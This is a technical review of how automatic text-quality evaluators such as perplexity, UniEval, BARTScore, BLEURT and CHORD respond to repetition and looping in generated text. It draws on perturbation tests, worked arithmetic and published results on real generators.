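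Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, conclude that the training objective, the data, the model's internal workings and the way it chooses tokens all contribute to loops. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) adds that reaching an impasse in an argument can trigger repetition in reasoning models. These explanations differ, but they are all compatible with the finding that matters for scoring, that copies are easy for an ordinary language model to predict.

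### How the average improves

A made-up example shows how much a loop can change the score. Suppose a text of 250 tokens has a perplexity of 21.8. Its average surprisal is log 21.8 = 3.08 nats, or 770 nats in total. The text then repeats its last phrase for another 120 tokens, each with a surprisal of 0.05 nats. These tokens add only 6 nats, so the new average is 776/370 = 2.10 nats, and the perplexity is about 8.2. The total hardly changes as the loop gets longer, while the average keeps falling:

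| Repeated tokens added | Total surprisal (nats) | Average (nats per token) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 3.08 | 21.8 |
| 40 | 772 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 120 | 776 | 2.10 | 8.2 |
| 250 | 783 | 1.57 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 820 | 0.66 | 1.9 |

Adding k tokens with average surprisal c to a text of N tokens with average surprisal L changes the average by k(c − L)/(N + k), so the average falls whenever the new tokens are more predictable than the existing text. UniEval's fluency score rises for the same reason when a text repeats a sentence that scores above the mean. BARTScore would rise from −3.08 to −2.10 with the same surprisals.

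The result does not depend much on the assumed 0.05 nats. When He et al. plotted the probabilities for a text that ends by repeating "hard to miss.", the first extra copy was only slightly more probable than the original, and later copies became increasingly probable. If the first four repeated tokens in the example had the full surprisal of 3.08 nats each and the rest had 0.05, the perplexity would still fall to 8.4. If all 120 had 0.5 nats each, it would fall to 9.4. He et al. measured a drop of about this size when they added loops to real paragraphs.

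### Why the total is no better

Using the total surprisal instead of the average removes the reward for looping, since no token has a negative surprisal. But every addition then makes the score worse, however good it is, and an empty text would have the best possible score. A text of 100 tokens with the same average as the example has a total of 308 nats, so it scores better than the text of 250 tokens, which has a total of 770.

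The total also barely penalizes a loop. The 120 repeated tokens add 6 nats, about as much as two ordinary tokens. A useful new sentence of 20 tokens would add about 62 nats, so the text would score better with the loop than with the new sentence.

Comparing only texts of equal length would remove the advantage of short texts, but repetitive text would again score better, because the total and the average rank texts of the same length identically. The looped text of 370 tokens has a total of 776 nats, while 370 tokens of ordinary text have about 1,140.

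He et al. found the same trade-off with BARTScore when they submitted an entire news article as its own summary. Without averaging, the copied article scored lower, but they advise against this as a general solution because it would favor summaries that are too short.

### A related argument about choosing models

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that perplexity can fail to reveal a model's errors. They study perplexity as a way to choose between models, and their main example is a task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones.

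Suppose a model confidently and correctly copies some string at every length. An earlier theorem shows that, for a broad class of language models, changing one bit in a sufficiently long input hardly changes the output probabilities. If one bit of such an input is changed, the model will therefore still produce the original string and get that bit wrong. In a 1,000-bit string, if the wrong bit has a surprisal of 10 nats and the other 999 have a surprisal of almost zero, the average is 0.01 nats and the perplexity is 1.01. As the string gets longer, the perplexity approaches that of a perfect copy.

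Veličković and colleagues tested this with a string of zeros and the same string with a one at the end. They used a small model trained for the task and Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google. In both models, the perplexities of the two strings converged as they grew longer, while the probability of the correct final bit collapsed. The results for Gemma were noisier.

They also argue that perplexity can favor a less accurate model even when there is only one token to predict. If a model always gives its chosen answer a probability of q and is right a fraction a of the time, its average surprisal on a yes/no task is

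−a log q − (1 − a) log(1 − q)

A model that is right 70 percent of the time with q = 0.70 has a perplexity of 1.84, while one that is right 75 percent of the time with q = 0.95 has a worse perplexity of 2.20, because it gives the right answer a probability of only 0.05 whenever it is wrong. In an experiment where a model had to tell whether a string contained an odd number of ones, versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate on strings of familiar length. On much longer strings this relationship disappeared, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities.

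Much of this does not apply to evaluating generated text. Veličković and colleagues compare models on a known correct answer, whereas an evaluator uses one model to compare texts that have no single correct version. The theorem about changed bits and the argument about confidence both concern how accurately the model predicts, which is not the problem when a text loops.

The effect of averaging carries over to loops, but the error takes a different form. In the copying task, the error is one surprising token among many predictable ones, while in a loop the predictable tokens are the error. An evaluator that looked for the most surprising token could find the wrong bit in the copying task, but it would miss the loop. Veličković and colleagues do not offer an alternative to perplexity for cases where nobody can measure accuracy.

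### Perplexity as a target

Perplexity is more useful as a measure of how close a text comes to the value typical of human writing. Human text is not as predictable as possible, so a value far below the typical one is suspicious, as is one far above it. Holtzman and colleagues compared methods of generating text in this way in 2019. In the tests by He and colleagues, human-written Wikipedia paragraphs had an average GPT-2 perplexity of 21.8 or 25.6, depending on the test, while most kinds of degenerate text scored between 4 and 18. Choosing the text with the lowest perplexity would therefore favor degenerate text, which would usually be rejected if the choice were based on closeness to the human average.

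To set the target perplexity, a researcher needs to score human texts of the same kind and length with the same model. Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 had a perplexity of 18.0 on human passages of 512 tokens but 26.0 on passages of 50 tokens, where it had less context to use. The choice of scoring model also matters because GPT-2 models tend to give lower perplexities to text from generators built on the same model, as He and colleagues found. A low perplexity can therefore reflect this shared model rather than repetition.

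A small amount of repetition may not change perplexity enough to be noticed. Suppose a text of 280 tokens has a perplexity of 21.8. If a 20-token sentence is repeated at the end, and each repeated token has a loss of 0.05 nats, the perplexity falls to 17.8. Many good texts probably differ from the average by more than that.

A bad text can also reach the target score because two faults cancel out. For example, 250 tokens of near-gibberish with an average surprisal of 5 nats have a perplexity of 148. If 158 looped tokens at 0.05 nats follow, the average for the whole text is 3.08 nats, the same as for the good text in the earlier example. He et al. found a case that doesn't depend on this balancing. They strung common three-word sequences together at random and, depending on how many different sequences they drew from, got perplexities of 19.9 and 27.4, on either side of the human value of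 25.6.

Calculating perplexity over short stretches of the text would expose the first of these failures, because a 50-token stretch entirely inside the loop has a perplexity of about 1.05 regardless of the rest of the text. This method would miss the random sequences if their surprisal is spread evenly, and it would also flag deliberate repetition, such as a song's chorus or a legal formula.

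## Tests that insert repetition into good text

UniEval's averaging and the predictability of copied text both suggest that evaluators will miss repetition or even reward it. A perturbation test can check this directly. The tester inserts one known error into a good text and scores both versions with the same evaluator. The evaluator fails if the damaged version does not score lower.

The tester knows that the version with added repetition is worse, so nobody has to rate the texts, and a test can cover thousands of them with any amount of repetition. Collections of human ratings cover only the faults that the rated systems happened to produce. SummEval, for example, contains little heavy repetition.

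A tester who knows which version is worse still doesn't know how far the score should fall. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) asked people how much they would change their own score for each kind of damage. The team wrote 34 templates across six tasks, each template meant to damage one quality of the text, and tried them on 25 evaluators. For several templates, the evaluators' scores disagreed with the human ones.

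Some of these templates insert repetition. In dialogue, "I like ice creams" becomes "I like ice creams, ice creams", which counts against the quality "avoiding repetition". In text written from a table of data, "Beethoven was a German musician" gains the words "and German musician". The added words leave nothing out, but they count against data coverage, which is meant to measure whether the text mentions everything in the data. As in the guidelines for human judges, the same fault counts against different qualities in different tasks.

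### Copies of the last four tokens

In 2023, He and colleagues published the best-known test of repetition. They appended 10, 20 or 30 copies of the last four tokens to each human-written text, counting a punctuation mark as a token. A paragraph that ends "dissensions that occur." continues with "dissensions that occur. dissensions that occur." and so on. An evaluator fails if its average score for the damaged texts is no worse than for the originals.

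| Measure | Original | 10 copies | 20 copies | 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rep-4 | 0.007 | 0.165 | 0.287 | 0.378 |
| GPT-2 perplexity (lower counts as better) | 21.81 | 15.48 | 10.70 | 8.08 |
| RoBERTa masked perplexity (lower counts as better) | 2.635 | 2.241 | 2.019 | 1.867 |
| BARTScore, precision | −2.718 | −2.122 | −1.675 | −1.451 |
| BARTScore, faithfulness | −1.376 | −1.486 | −1.224 | −1.091 |
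| BARTScore, recall | −3.249 | −3.246 | −3.251 | −3.252 |
| BLEURT | 0.716 | 0.666 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

The first three rows cover 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, the BARTScore rows cover 100 news summaries, and the BLEURT row covers 1,000 translations from German. The BARTScore rows use a BART model fine-tuned on news summaries.

Both kinds of perplexity improved every time the number of copies increased. With 30 copies, more than a third of the four-word sequences were repeats, and GPT-2 perplexity was 8.08, little more than a third of its original value. This perplexity is close to the 8.2 in the previous section's made-up example.

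The copies raised the score from BARTScore's precision version from −2.718 to −1.451 but hardly changed the recall version's score, as expected from the tokens each version counts. He et al. list every version of BARTScore as failing on repetition, but this recall version fails to penalize the copies rather than rewarding them.

The faithfulness version, which predicts the summary from the source article, got slightly worse with 10 copies before it improved. The original summaries were already easy to predict from the article, so the copies had less room to improve the average. The summaries' total surprisal of 83 nats and average of 1.376 per token imply a length of about 60 tokens. By the same arithmetic, the first 40 or so added tokens averaged roughly 1.6 nats each, which made the score worse. Later tokens averaged about 0.6 nats each, so the score improved past its original value. Adding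 a short loop can therefore lower a text's rating from this kind of evaluator, while adding a long one can raise it.

Evaluators may catch a single repeated word more easily than a long loop. In another test, He and colleagues repeated randomly chosen tokens once, as in "She went to to the office." Their list of failures has no separate entry for this error, but it includes a few unspecified fluency errors that BARTScore's recall version missed, and repeated words may be among them.

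### BLEURT, NUBIA and the Munich study

BLEURT is a language model fine-tuned on human ratings to compare a candidate text with a reference. All its scores for damaged translations in the table are below its score for the originals, so it passes the basic test. But its score rises from 0.666 with 10 copies to 0.689 with 30, so a developer who used it to choose between two looping translations would tend to pick the one with the longer loop.

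Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022) found something similar a year earlier in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*. They took news texts and repeated a phrase from the end of a sentence more and more times, until the number of repetitions equalled the number of tokens in the original sentence. In their example, a sentence about a soccer player who is "in great form" repeats "and in great form" more than a dozen times. All the evaluators compared the damaged text with the original, and most should have given an undamaged copy a score near 1.

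At the highest level of repetition, BERTScore, which matches words by their vector representations, fell to zero. BLEU and MoverScore, another vector-based evaluator, ended at around 0.2. BLEURT levelled off at 0.76 after the first few repetitions. NUBIA, which combines three language models, fell to 0.50 and then rose to 0.52 as the repetition increased.

BLEURT's score fell much further, to 0.14, when Koch and colleagues deleted nearly all the words instead of repeating phrases. Sentences with a single negation added, such as "he's not a very complete player", averaged 0.77, about the same as sentences with the maximum number of repetitions. These two errors are hard to compare because a negation reverses the meaning, while a repeated phrase leaves the original sentence readable.

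BLEURT's training may explain its low sensitivity to repetition. According to Koch and colleagues, its developers altered sentences by dropping words, translating them into another language and back, and replacing words with a model's guesses. None of these alterations repeats anything, so BLEURT's training may have the same gap as UniEval's coherence training. NUBIA and BLEURT were the only two evaluators in the comparison that were themselves trained models, and they were the two least sensitive to repetition. With so few evaluators, this could be a coincidence.

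Koch and colleagues collected no human ratings, so they could not say how low the scores should have been. A tolerant reader might defend BLEURT's 0.76 because the original content is still there. The missing ratings matter less for NUBIA, since few readers would prefer the sentence with more repetitions.

### What is known about UniEval from the 2023 tests

UniEval is not among the evaluators that He and colleagues list as failing on repetition. They ran most tests on every evaluator and mainly reported the failures, so UniEval probably passed, but they published no score for it.

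Even a clear pass would be weak evidence that UniEval penalizes repeated sentences. When the last four tokens end in a full stop, as in "dissensions that occur.", UniEval's code would normally treat each copy as a separate sentence. The fluency model may give such a fragment a low score because it is ungrammatical, a reason that wouldn't apply to a repeated sentence that is complete and grammatical. The test may therefore have measured UniEval's response to fragments rather than to repetition.

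UniEval failed other tests in the same study. When He and colleagues replaced each summary with "Answer: Yes, this is a really coherent and consistent summary" and a similar claim of relevance, UniEval's overall score rose from 0.864 to 0.905. Using the whole source article as the summary raised the score to 0.920, although a full copy does not violate any of the four definitions. The text "Answer: Yes Yes Yes Yes" scored only 0.729 overall but 0.887 for fluency, compared with 0.919 for the real summaries. UniEval's overall score also failed a test that cut off the ends of summaries.

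Failing a perturbation test is stronger evidence than passing one, because a failure shows that the evaluator can go wrong, while a pass covers only one form of one error. In slides for a talk, He, Zhang and colleagues report that every evaluator they covered that uses a pretrained language model failed at least one test. BLEU passed all their translation tests, even though it usually agrees less well with human ratings than neural evaluators do.

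### Random phrases and copied halves

Repetition also occurs in texts that were bad to begin with. Besides the random three-word sequences mentioned earlier, He and colleagues strung together common four-word sequences from Wikipedia articles. The resulting 256-token texts read like "in the middle of the site of the the course of the" and fooled the evaluators more easily than the three-word sequences did.

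| Text | GPT-2 perplexity | Masked perplexity | rep-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 25.64 | 2.994 | 0.019 |
| Drawn from the 10 most common sequences | 4.46 | 1.139 | 0.539 |
| Drawn from the 50 most common | 11.64 | 2.469 | 0.199 |
| Drawn from the 100 most common | 18.16 | 3.971 | 0.120 |

This result has two causes. A 256-token text has room for 64 four-word sequences, so with only 10 to choose from, each occurs about six times and the model can copy earlier occurrences. Common phrases are also easy to predict the first time they appear, because their first words largely determine the last ones. In an example that He and colleagues plotted, the probability was highest at the end of each sequence. With 100 sequences to choose from, there is less copying, and masked perplexity was correctly worse than for human text, but GPT-2 perplexity was still better.

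The evaluators for translation and summarization did not have this problem. He et al. suggest that random phrases match the source or reference too poorly, which would explain why having a text to compare with helps here. The comparison did not help BARTScore with the appended copies, where the rest of the text was a good summary.

A more recent test separates copying from common phrases. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, wrote simple programs that generate nonsense without a trained model. One of them lists the 64 most common tokens in a collection of news sentences, in order of frequency, then repeats the list once to make 128 tokens. The output had a GPT-2 perplexity of 29.4, compared with 56.9 for human-written text from the same collection.

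On longer texts of 1,024 tokens, a list of 400 common tokens written about two and a half times had a perplexity of 19.6. Human web text had 17.1, and 11 of the 12 trained generators did worse than the list. A program that picked tokens at random for the first half of a text and copied them for the second half had a perplexity of 40.8. A program that picked every token at random had 99.9, but it chose from 64 common tokens while the copying program chose from 5,000, so the difference does not measure the effect of copying alone.

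Researchers working on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps, know that repetition can lower perplexity. According to *Generative Frontiers* (2026), this is why they also report unigram entropy, which measures how varied a text's words are and falls if the text is made up of a few words repeated many times.

But unigram entropy ignores order, so a long loop with a varied vocabulary can pass. The repeated list of 400 tokens had an entropy of 5.93, above the 5.48 of human text. Rep-4 would catch it, because only 400 of the text's 1,021 four-token sequences are distinct, which gives a rep-4 of 0.61. For the text with a copied second half, rep-4 would be about 0.5.

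### Duplicated sentences in the CHORD study

In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) repeated whole sentences of a good text, which none of the tests above does. This was part of a larger test of their own evaluator, CHORD.

CHORD compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human-written ones and gives a single score to the whole collection. It puts each text into a prompt that asks what the passage means "in one word", considering its coherence and the ordering of its ideas. The program does not use the model's answer. It takes the internal vector from which the model, Qwen3.5-27B, would produce that answer. The distance between the generated texts G and the human-written texts R is then

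distance = average k(g, g′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 × average k(g, r)

where g and g′ are vectors from G, r and r′ are vectors from R, and k is a similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 for distant ones. If texts are as similar across the two collections as they are within each one, the distance is about zero.

For the test, Liu and colleagues chose 500 human-written passages of 100 to 400 words from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit. They damaged them in nine ways:

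- A language model introduced contradictions, reversed causes and effects, broke transitions between sentences or changed the topic.
- Simple programs shuffled the sentences, shuffled the words within sentences or duplicated sentences.
- Other programs replaced sentences with ones from unrelated documents or from diffusion models.

The duplication test repeats each selected sentence once, immediately after the original. At the highest level it repeats every sentence, so a passage A B C D becomes A A B B C C D D. If the sentences have 20 words each, rep-4 is about 0.43.

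As a control, a language model also paraphrased up to three sentences in each passage while keeping their meaning. An evaluator's score might change with any change in wording, so the control shows how much it changes when the rewording is harmless.

The evaluators use different scales, so Liu and colleagues standardized their responses. For an evaluator that scores individual texts, let s be the absolute difference between the mean score of the damaged passages and the mean score of a separate set of human-written passages. They also drew pairs of human-written sets 200 times and computed the same difference for each pair. If these differences have a mean of μ₀ and a standard deviation of σ₀, the standardized response is

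z = (s − μ₀) ÷ σ₀

A response near 0 means the damaged passages differ from human text about as much as two sets of human text differ from each other. Liu and colleagues count an error as detected if the response to it is reliably larger than the response to the heaviest paraphrasing. To check this, they resample the 500 passages 200 times and require the lower end of the 95 percent interval for the difference to be above zero.

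| Evaluator | Every sentence duplicated | Harmless paraphrase | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 62.4 | 1.4 | yes |
| Unigram entropy | 0.9 | 2.6 | no |
| UniEval, fluency | 1.4 | 3.5 | no |
| UniEval, adapted coherence question | 23.2 | 1.1 | yes |
| BARTScore without a source | 30.3 | −0.6 | yes |
| CHORD | 857 | 6.0 | yes |

UniEval's fluency score responded less to the duplication of every sentence than to a harmless paraphrase, as expected from the averaging argument. The score is sensitive to some other errors, with a response of 99.4 when the words within sentences were out of order.

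The averaging argument also predicts the same response for shuffled sentences as for duplicated ones, but the response was 2.4 for shuffled sentences and 1.4 for duplicated ones. The argument assumes that the code finds the same sentences in both versions. A heading or a sentence without a full stop can merge with whatever follows it, so reordering can produce slightly different sentences, which may explain the gap.

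Unigram entropy misses the duplicates for a similar reason. If every word occurs twice as often, its share of the text stays the same, and so does the entropy.

The adapted coherence question detected the duplicates, but its result is not UniEval's usual coherence score. The passages have no source document, so Liu and colleagues gave the model only the passage and asked, "Is this a coherent and logically consistent passage?" They also used a different version of the model, unieval-intermediate, whose name suggests it comes from the first stage of training. If so, it never saw the second-stage examples, in which incoherent texts always contain a foreign sentence. The response of 23.2 shows that a UniEval model can react to duplicates when it receives the whole passage, but not how the finished model would score a summary that repeats itself.

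BARTScore also ran with an empty text in place of its usual source, so it measured only how predictable the passage was, much like perplexity.

Some evaluators that compare whole collections detected heavy duplication but missed lighter cases. An older method that uses BERT's vectors had a response of 60.7 at the highest level of duplication but only 1.8 at the lowest, which was not reliably different from the control. At the lowest level, a tenth of the sentences were duplicated, with at least one in each passage. CHORD and perplexity both detected the duplication at this level, with responses of 293 and 9.7.

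CHORD detected all nine errors at the highest level. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the test around the property CHORD is meant to measure, so its advantage here may not carry over fully to other texts. An evaluator whose scores hardly vary between sets of human text will have large responses to small differences, so the size of a response doesn't measure how bad the text is.

### Why perplexity passes one test and fails the other

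He and colleagues report that perplexity fails on repetition, while Liu and colleagues found that repetition is one of the errors it detects best. Both groups used GPT-2 Large, but their results are compatible because their tests measure different things.

A metric passes the 2023 test if its score gets worse when the text does. Perplexity fails because it improves when repetition is added. In the CHORD study, a metric detects the change if its score moves away from the typical value for human text in either direction. The formula for z uses an absolute difference, so an implausibly good score counts as detection as well as a bad one.

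Shuffling words makes text harder to predict, which should raise perplexity, while duplicating sentences should lower it. Perplexity's standardized responses were 46.9 for shuffling and 62.4 for duplication. Both are positive, so they don't show that the two errors moved perplexity in opposite directions.

The duplicates in the CHORD study very probably improved perplexity and BARTScore, although each sentence occurs only twice. In the 2023 test, appending copies improved both scores, at least once there were enough copies. Franca and Tong also report that perplexity tends to improve across generators as repetition increases.

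No comparable evidence exists for the adapted UniEval question. Its published z of 23.2 could come from a model that penalizes duplicates or from one that prefers them, because z depends on the size of the change in mean score, not its direction. Suppose human-written passages have a mean coherence score of 0.80, and the means of two sets of them typically differ by 0.008, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Whether duplication lowers the mean to 0.70 or raises it to 0.90, the difference is 0.10 and z is (0.10 − 0.008)/0.004 = 23.

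Whether repetition raises or lowers the score affects how a developer can use it. A developer who has human text for comparison can flag unusual collections of text by a large difference in either direction. But a developer who picks the best of several outputs, or rewards a model in training, favors the highest scores, and would end up favoring duplicates if the evaluator scores them higher. A reader who saw only the word "detected" could easily assume that the evaluator is safe for both purposes.

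### How inserted repetition differs from natural loops

A tester can insert a loop that no model would have produced. A generator falls into a loop because the repeated words have become probable, and in Mahaut and Franzon's experiment such loops started out more predictable than ones placed in the prompt. Scores based on probability may therefore improve sooner in natural loops than in inserted ones. The small drop in the score from BARTScore's faithfulness version after 10 copies might not have occurred if a similar model had written the loop.

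The tests also leave out the most familiar kind of loop, a whole sentence repeated ten or a hundred times. The 2023 test adds as many as 30 copies of a phrase, but the phrase is only four tokens long. The CHORD study repeats whole sentences, but writes each only twice. The averaging argument applies to UniEval's fluency score for any number of copies. No such argument exists for its coherence score, and results from two adjacent copies are weak evidence of how it would score a hundred.

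Reworded repetition is missing too, although it would be easy to add. Liu and colleagues already replaced up to three sentences in each passage with paraphrases. Keeping each original sentence and adding its paraphrase after it would make the text repeat a point in different words. Rep-4 scores would barely change, so this test would show whether neural evaluators detect such repetition better than counting does.

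Where the tester inserts an error can decide the result. He and colleagues found this with MAUVE, another evaluator that compares collections of texts, using vectors from GPT-2. Ten random tokens at the start of each text lowered the score only from 0.961 to 0.949, but ten at the end lowered it to 0.005. MAUVE uses the vector of the last token, which in GPT-2 mostly reflects nearby text. Appended copies are always at the end, so the same evaluator might behave quite differently on a text in which a model loops for a while and then returns to its subject.

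A perturbation test inserts an error into good human writing. Loops in real generated text often come with other faults, such as invented facts or a missing answer, and an evaluator may give a low score because of those. An evaluator that fails the test could therefore seem to recognize loops in practice. He and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial errors do not cover real-world errors well, and Liu and colleagues describe their test as diagnostic and say it leaves out many failures of real generators.

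Finally, the tester decides how many texts contain the error, usually all of them. If a real system loops in one output out of a thousand, its average score will hardly change whether the evaluator rewards or penalizes loops. An evaluator that rewards loops can do much more harm when a program uses it to score many outputs for one prompt and keeps the best, because the program can then choose a single looping output with an inflated score.

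## Failures seen in the output of real systems

The output of real systems shows how models repeat themselves when no tester has chosen the form or amount of repetition. One confirmed case proves that an evaluator can miss a loop in practice, but it seldom shows how often this happens. Researchers tend to report the cases they noticed, and few count the loops or score the looping texts separately.

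### PRIMERA's repeated sentences

In *GLIMMER*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that built CHORD, report a case involving UniEval. GLIMMER is a program that summarizes several documents about the same event by grouping related sentences and condensing each group into one sentence. It needs no training on example summaries. The team compared it with Summpip, an older program of the same kind, and with PRIMERA, a language model pretrained for summarizing several documents at once. They tested PRIMERA both after fine-tuning on example summaries and "zero-shot", without that fine-tuning.

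Their appendix gives UniEval scores on Multi-News, a collection of news articles with summaries written by professional editors:

| System | Fluency | Coherence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summpip | 0.506 | 0.264 | 0.794 |
| PRIMERA, fine-tuned | 0.591 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| GLIMMER-TTR | 0.549 | 0.351 | 0.818 |
| GLIMMER-Distance | 0.535 | 0.370 | 0.809 |

The GLIMMER team confirmed that zero-shot PRIMERA, one of the main systems in their paper, sometimes repeats sentences continuously. UniEval had trouble recognizing these cases and could still score them very high for fluency and coherence, even higher than the editors' summaries. The team therefore left PRIMERA out of the UniEval results and called UniEval a supplementary experiment.

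One PRIMERA summary printed in the paper, probably from the zero-shot version, repeats itself. The first sentence reports that a county voted to leave California. The second quotes a rancher who wants local government and lists the two posts he holds. The third repeats the quotation and the posts, leaving out only three words. Not counting punctuation, the summary has 100 words, and 32 of its 97 four-word sequences are repeats, so its rep-4 is 0.33, high enough that a simple count would have flagged it.

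The paper does not report UniEval's scores for zero-shot PRIMERA or the editors' summaries, how many summaries looped, or how many the team read. The wording suggests that the looping summaries received high scores, but without the figures, the average may have been high mainly because most summaries did not loop. The omission also favored GLIMMER, which would probably have scored worse in the comparison. Reporting separate scores for summaries with and without loops would have been more informative than reporting none.

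In the paper's human evaluation, three annotators rated summaries of 50 sets of documents on a scale from 1 to 5. Zero-shot PRIMERA came first of four systems in both fluency and coherence, averaging 3.68 and 2.76, against 3.54 and 2.50 for GLIMMER-TTR. An evaluator that put zero-shot PRIMERA ahead of GLIMMER on these qualities would therefore have agreed with the annotators. The comparison with the editors' summaries is still suspicious. The annotators did not rate those summaries, but PRIMERA's coherence rating of 2.76 out of 5 leaves plenty of room for a higher one.

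The annotators also differed in how they treated repetition. Their instructions defined fluency as a quality of individual sentences, but some annotators still counted continuous repetition against fluency rather than coherence.

Zero-shot PRIMERA did less well when its summaries were compared with the editors' summaries. Its BERTScore recall, which measures how much of the reference the summary covers, was 52.9, compared with 58.4 for Summpip. The gap in precision was much smaller, at 58.9 against 60.5. This pattern would be expected if repeated sentences took up space that new content could have filled, but a summary that leaves out content for any other reason would also show it.

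### Why UniEval may have reacted in one study and not in the other

The fluency scores are high because UniEval averages over sentences. The coherence scores are harder to reconcile with the CHORD study, in which duplicating sentences clearly changed the scores of a UniEval model with a different coherence question.

The GLIMMER team set the length of Multi-News summaries to 256 tokens. UniEval could therefore receive every copy of the repeated text, so UniEval's input limit cannot explain the result.

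The two results may not conflict, because the CHORD figures don't show whether the duplicates raised or lowered the score. If they lowered it, the different question, the different model version or the missing source document could explain why the results differ. The texts could also explain it, because the CHORD study duplicated every sentence in human-written passages, whereas only some of PRIMERA's summaries contained repetition.

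Formatting may also help explain why PRIMERA outscored the editors. In the example about the Californian county, the editors' summary is all in lower case and has stray spaces before some apostrophes, while PRIMERA's has normal capital letters. The annotators received all summaries in lower case, but the paper does not specify what UniEval received. If UniEval scored the texts as printed, capitalization alone could have given PRIMERA an advantage, at least in fluency.

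A small experiment would settle most of this. A researcher could take the zero-shot summaries that contain repeated sentences, give them and the editors' summaries the same formatting, and make a second version of each repetitive summary with the repeats deleted. Both UniEval models would then score both versions, each model using its own coherence question. A higher score after the deletion would mean that the evaluator penalizes repetition, and a lower score would mean that it rewards repetition. The two versions would otherwise be identical, so PRIMERA's general fluency could not affect the result.

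### How perplexity ranks real generators

For perplexity the published figures are more complete. As part of the CHORD study, Liu and colleagues had six language models generate text freely, without a prompt on any subject. They scored 5,000 samples of 512 tokens from each model and an equal amount of human-written web text, using GPT-2 Large to compute perplexity. Lower values count as better in both columns:

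| Source of the text | Perplexity | CHORD distance from human text (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 6.70 | 19.84 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 10.10 | 28.37 |
| Human writers | 18.94 | 0.17 |
| LangFlow | 18.98 | 52.58 |
| ELF-L | 23.15 | 51.19 |
| SEDD-small | 69.21 | 57.05 |
| MDLM | 73.92 | 57.97 |

Text from GPT-2 Large scores much better on perplexity than human writing does. The comparison favors GPT-2 Large because the same model generated and scored the text, and because it used nucleus sampling, which excludes the least probable tokens at each step. People often choose words to which a model assigns low probability.

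This result can occur without loops. The GPT-2 Large sample that the CHORD team printed is an orderly news report about a police officer in Winnipeg. However, readers did not prefer the model's text. In a small blind comparison of ten of its texts with human ones, two annotators chose the human text in 9 of 20 judgements and the model's in 6, and called the other 5 ties.

LangFlow is a more troubling case because its text has almost exactly the same perplexity as human text. A researcher who took the human value as the target, rather than the lowest score, would have rated it nearly perfect. In the blind comparison, the annotators preferred the human text to LangFlow's in 19 of 20 judgements and called the other a tie.

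One LangFlow sample collapses into text that resembles a broken photo gallery. It repeats the words "Arsenal" and "REUTERS" and a counter ending in "/16" without making a statement about anything. The repetitions vary slightly, but a reader would recognize the loop immediately. Liu and colleagues chose this sample to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how many of the 5,000 texts look like it. They expect most evaluators to detect a collapse this extreme.

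An average over thousands of texts can still hide such collapses. Franca and Tong printed a randomly chosen LangFlow sample that fails differently, as a rambling interview about a film, full of ungrammatical sentences. Ungrammatical sentences raise perplexity and loops usually lower it, so the two faults may partly cancel out in LangFlow's average. Neither study measured how much each fault contributes.

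The CHORD study also compares three sets of texts that differ only in how tokens were chosen. GPT-2 Medium continued human-written openings for 128 tokens. The continuations had a perplexity of 16.6 with nucleus sampling, 68.4 with a setting that made word choice much more random, and 2.9 when the model always chose the most probable token. The human continuations had a perplexity of 27.7.

In the experiments by Welleck and colleagues, always choosing the most probable token produced very repetitive text. The CHORD study does not report rep-4 for the continuations it generated this way, but their vocabulary was the least varied of all the sets. CHORD placed these continuations further from human writing than either of the other two sets from the same model, while perplexity ranked them first.

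### Perplexity falls when outputs become less varied

Perplexities also vary widely between studies of the same generator. Franca and Tong report 37.0 for LangFlow, about twice the value in the CHORD study, and 110.5 for MDLM, about one and a half times the CHORD value, although both groups scored the texts with GPT-2 Large. The two groups' values for human web text were much closer, at 17.1 and 18.9. The groups scored texts of different lengths, and differences in how they ran the generators may also have contributed to the gap.

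*Generative Frontiers* shows that one such setting, temperature, can reverse a ranking. Temperature controls how strongly a generator favors its most probable tokens, and lowering it makes output more predictable and less varied. The experiment compared three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, at temperatures between 0.875 and 1.0. Three combinations of temperatures produced different rankings of the same models by perplexity.

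The explanation is a formula that both papers use. Let h be the entropy of the generator's output per token, which measures how varied the output is, and let d be the divergence per token, which measures how far the generator's probabilities are from the scoring model's. Then

perplexity = exp(d + h)

A generator can therefore lower its perplexity either by becoming more like the scoring model or by becoming less varied. If h falls by 0.3 and d stays the same, the generator is no closer to the scoring model, but its perplexity is multiplied by e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74, for example falling from 40 to about 30.

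Franca and Tong apply this formula to an extreme case. Suppose the scoring model gives four texts probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. A generator that produces the texts with exactly these probabilities has an average surprisal of 1.33 nats per text. A generator that always produces the first text has a surprisal of only 0.92 nats, so it scores better than the generator that matches the model exactly.

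This is repetition across outputs, and checking each text by itself would miss it. If every output is the same well-written paragraph, rep-4 is close to zero for each copy. Any evaluator that scores texts one at a time and averages the results has the same problem, because a generator gets the best possible average by always producing the highest-scoring text.

Temperature had less drastic effects in the experiment with the three diffusion models. *Generative Frontiers* reports no obvious degenerate text, but it bases this on the unigram entropy of the outputs, not a count of loops. Most human web texts have an entropy between 5.2 and 5.7, as did most of the models' averages. The paper describes the averages as within about 0.3 of one another, yet in one of the three combinations they ranged from 5.07 to 5.89. Unigram entropy can also miss long loops, as Franca and Tong's repeated word list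 shows. The texts may well have been acceptable, but the published figures do not rule out loops.

As a remedy, the paper proposes running each generator at many temperatures and plotting perplexity against entropy. Researchers can then compare generators at the same entropy, so none gains an advantage from producing less varied text. Of the three generators, Duo had the best perplexity at the entropy typical of human text, and CANDI had the most varied output at the perplexity typical of human text.

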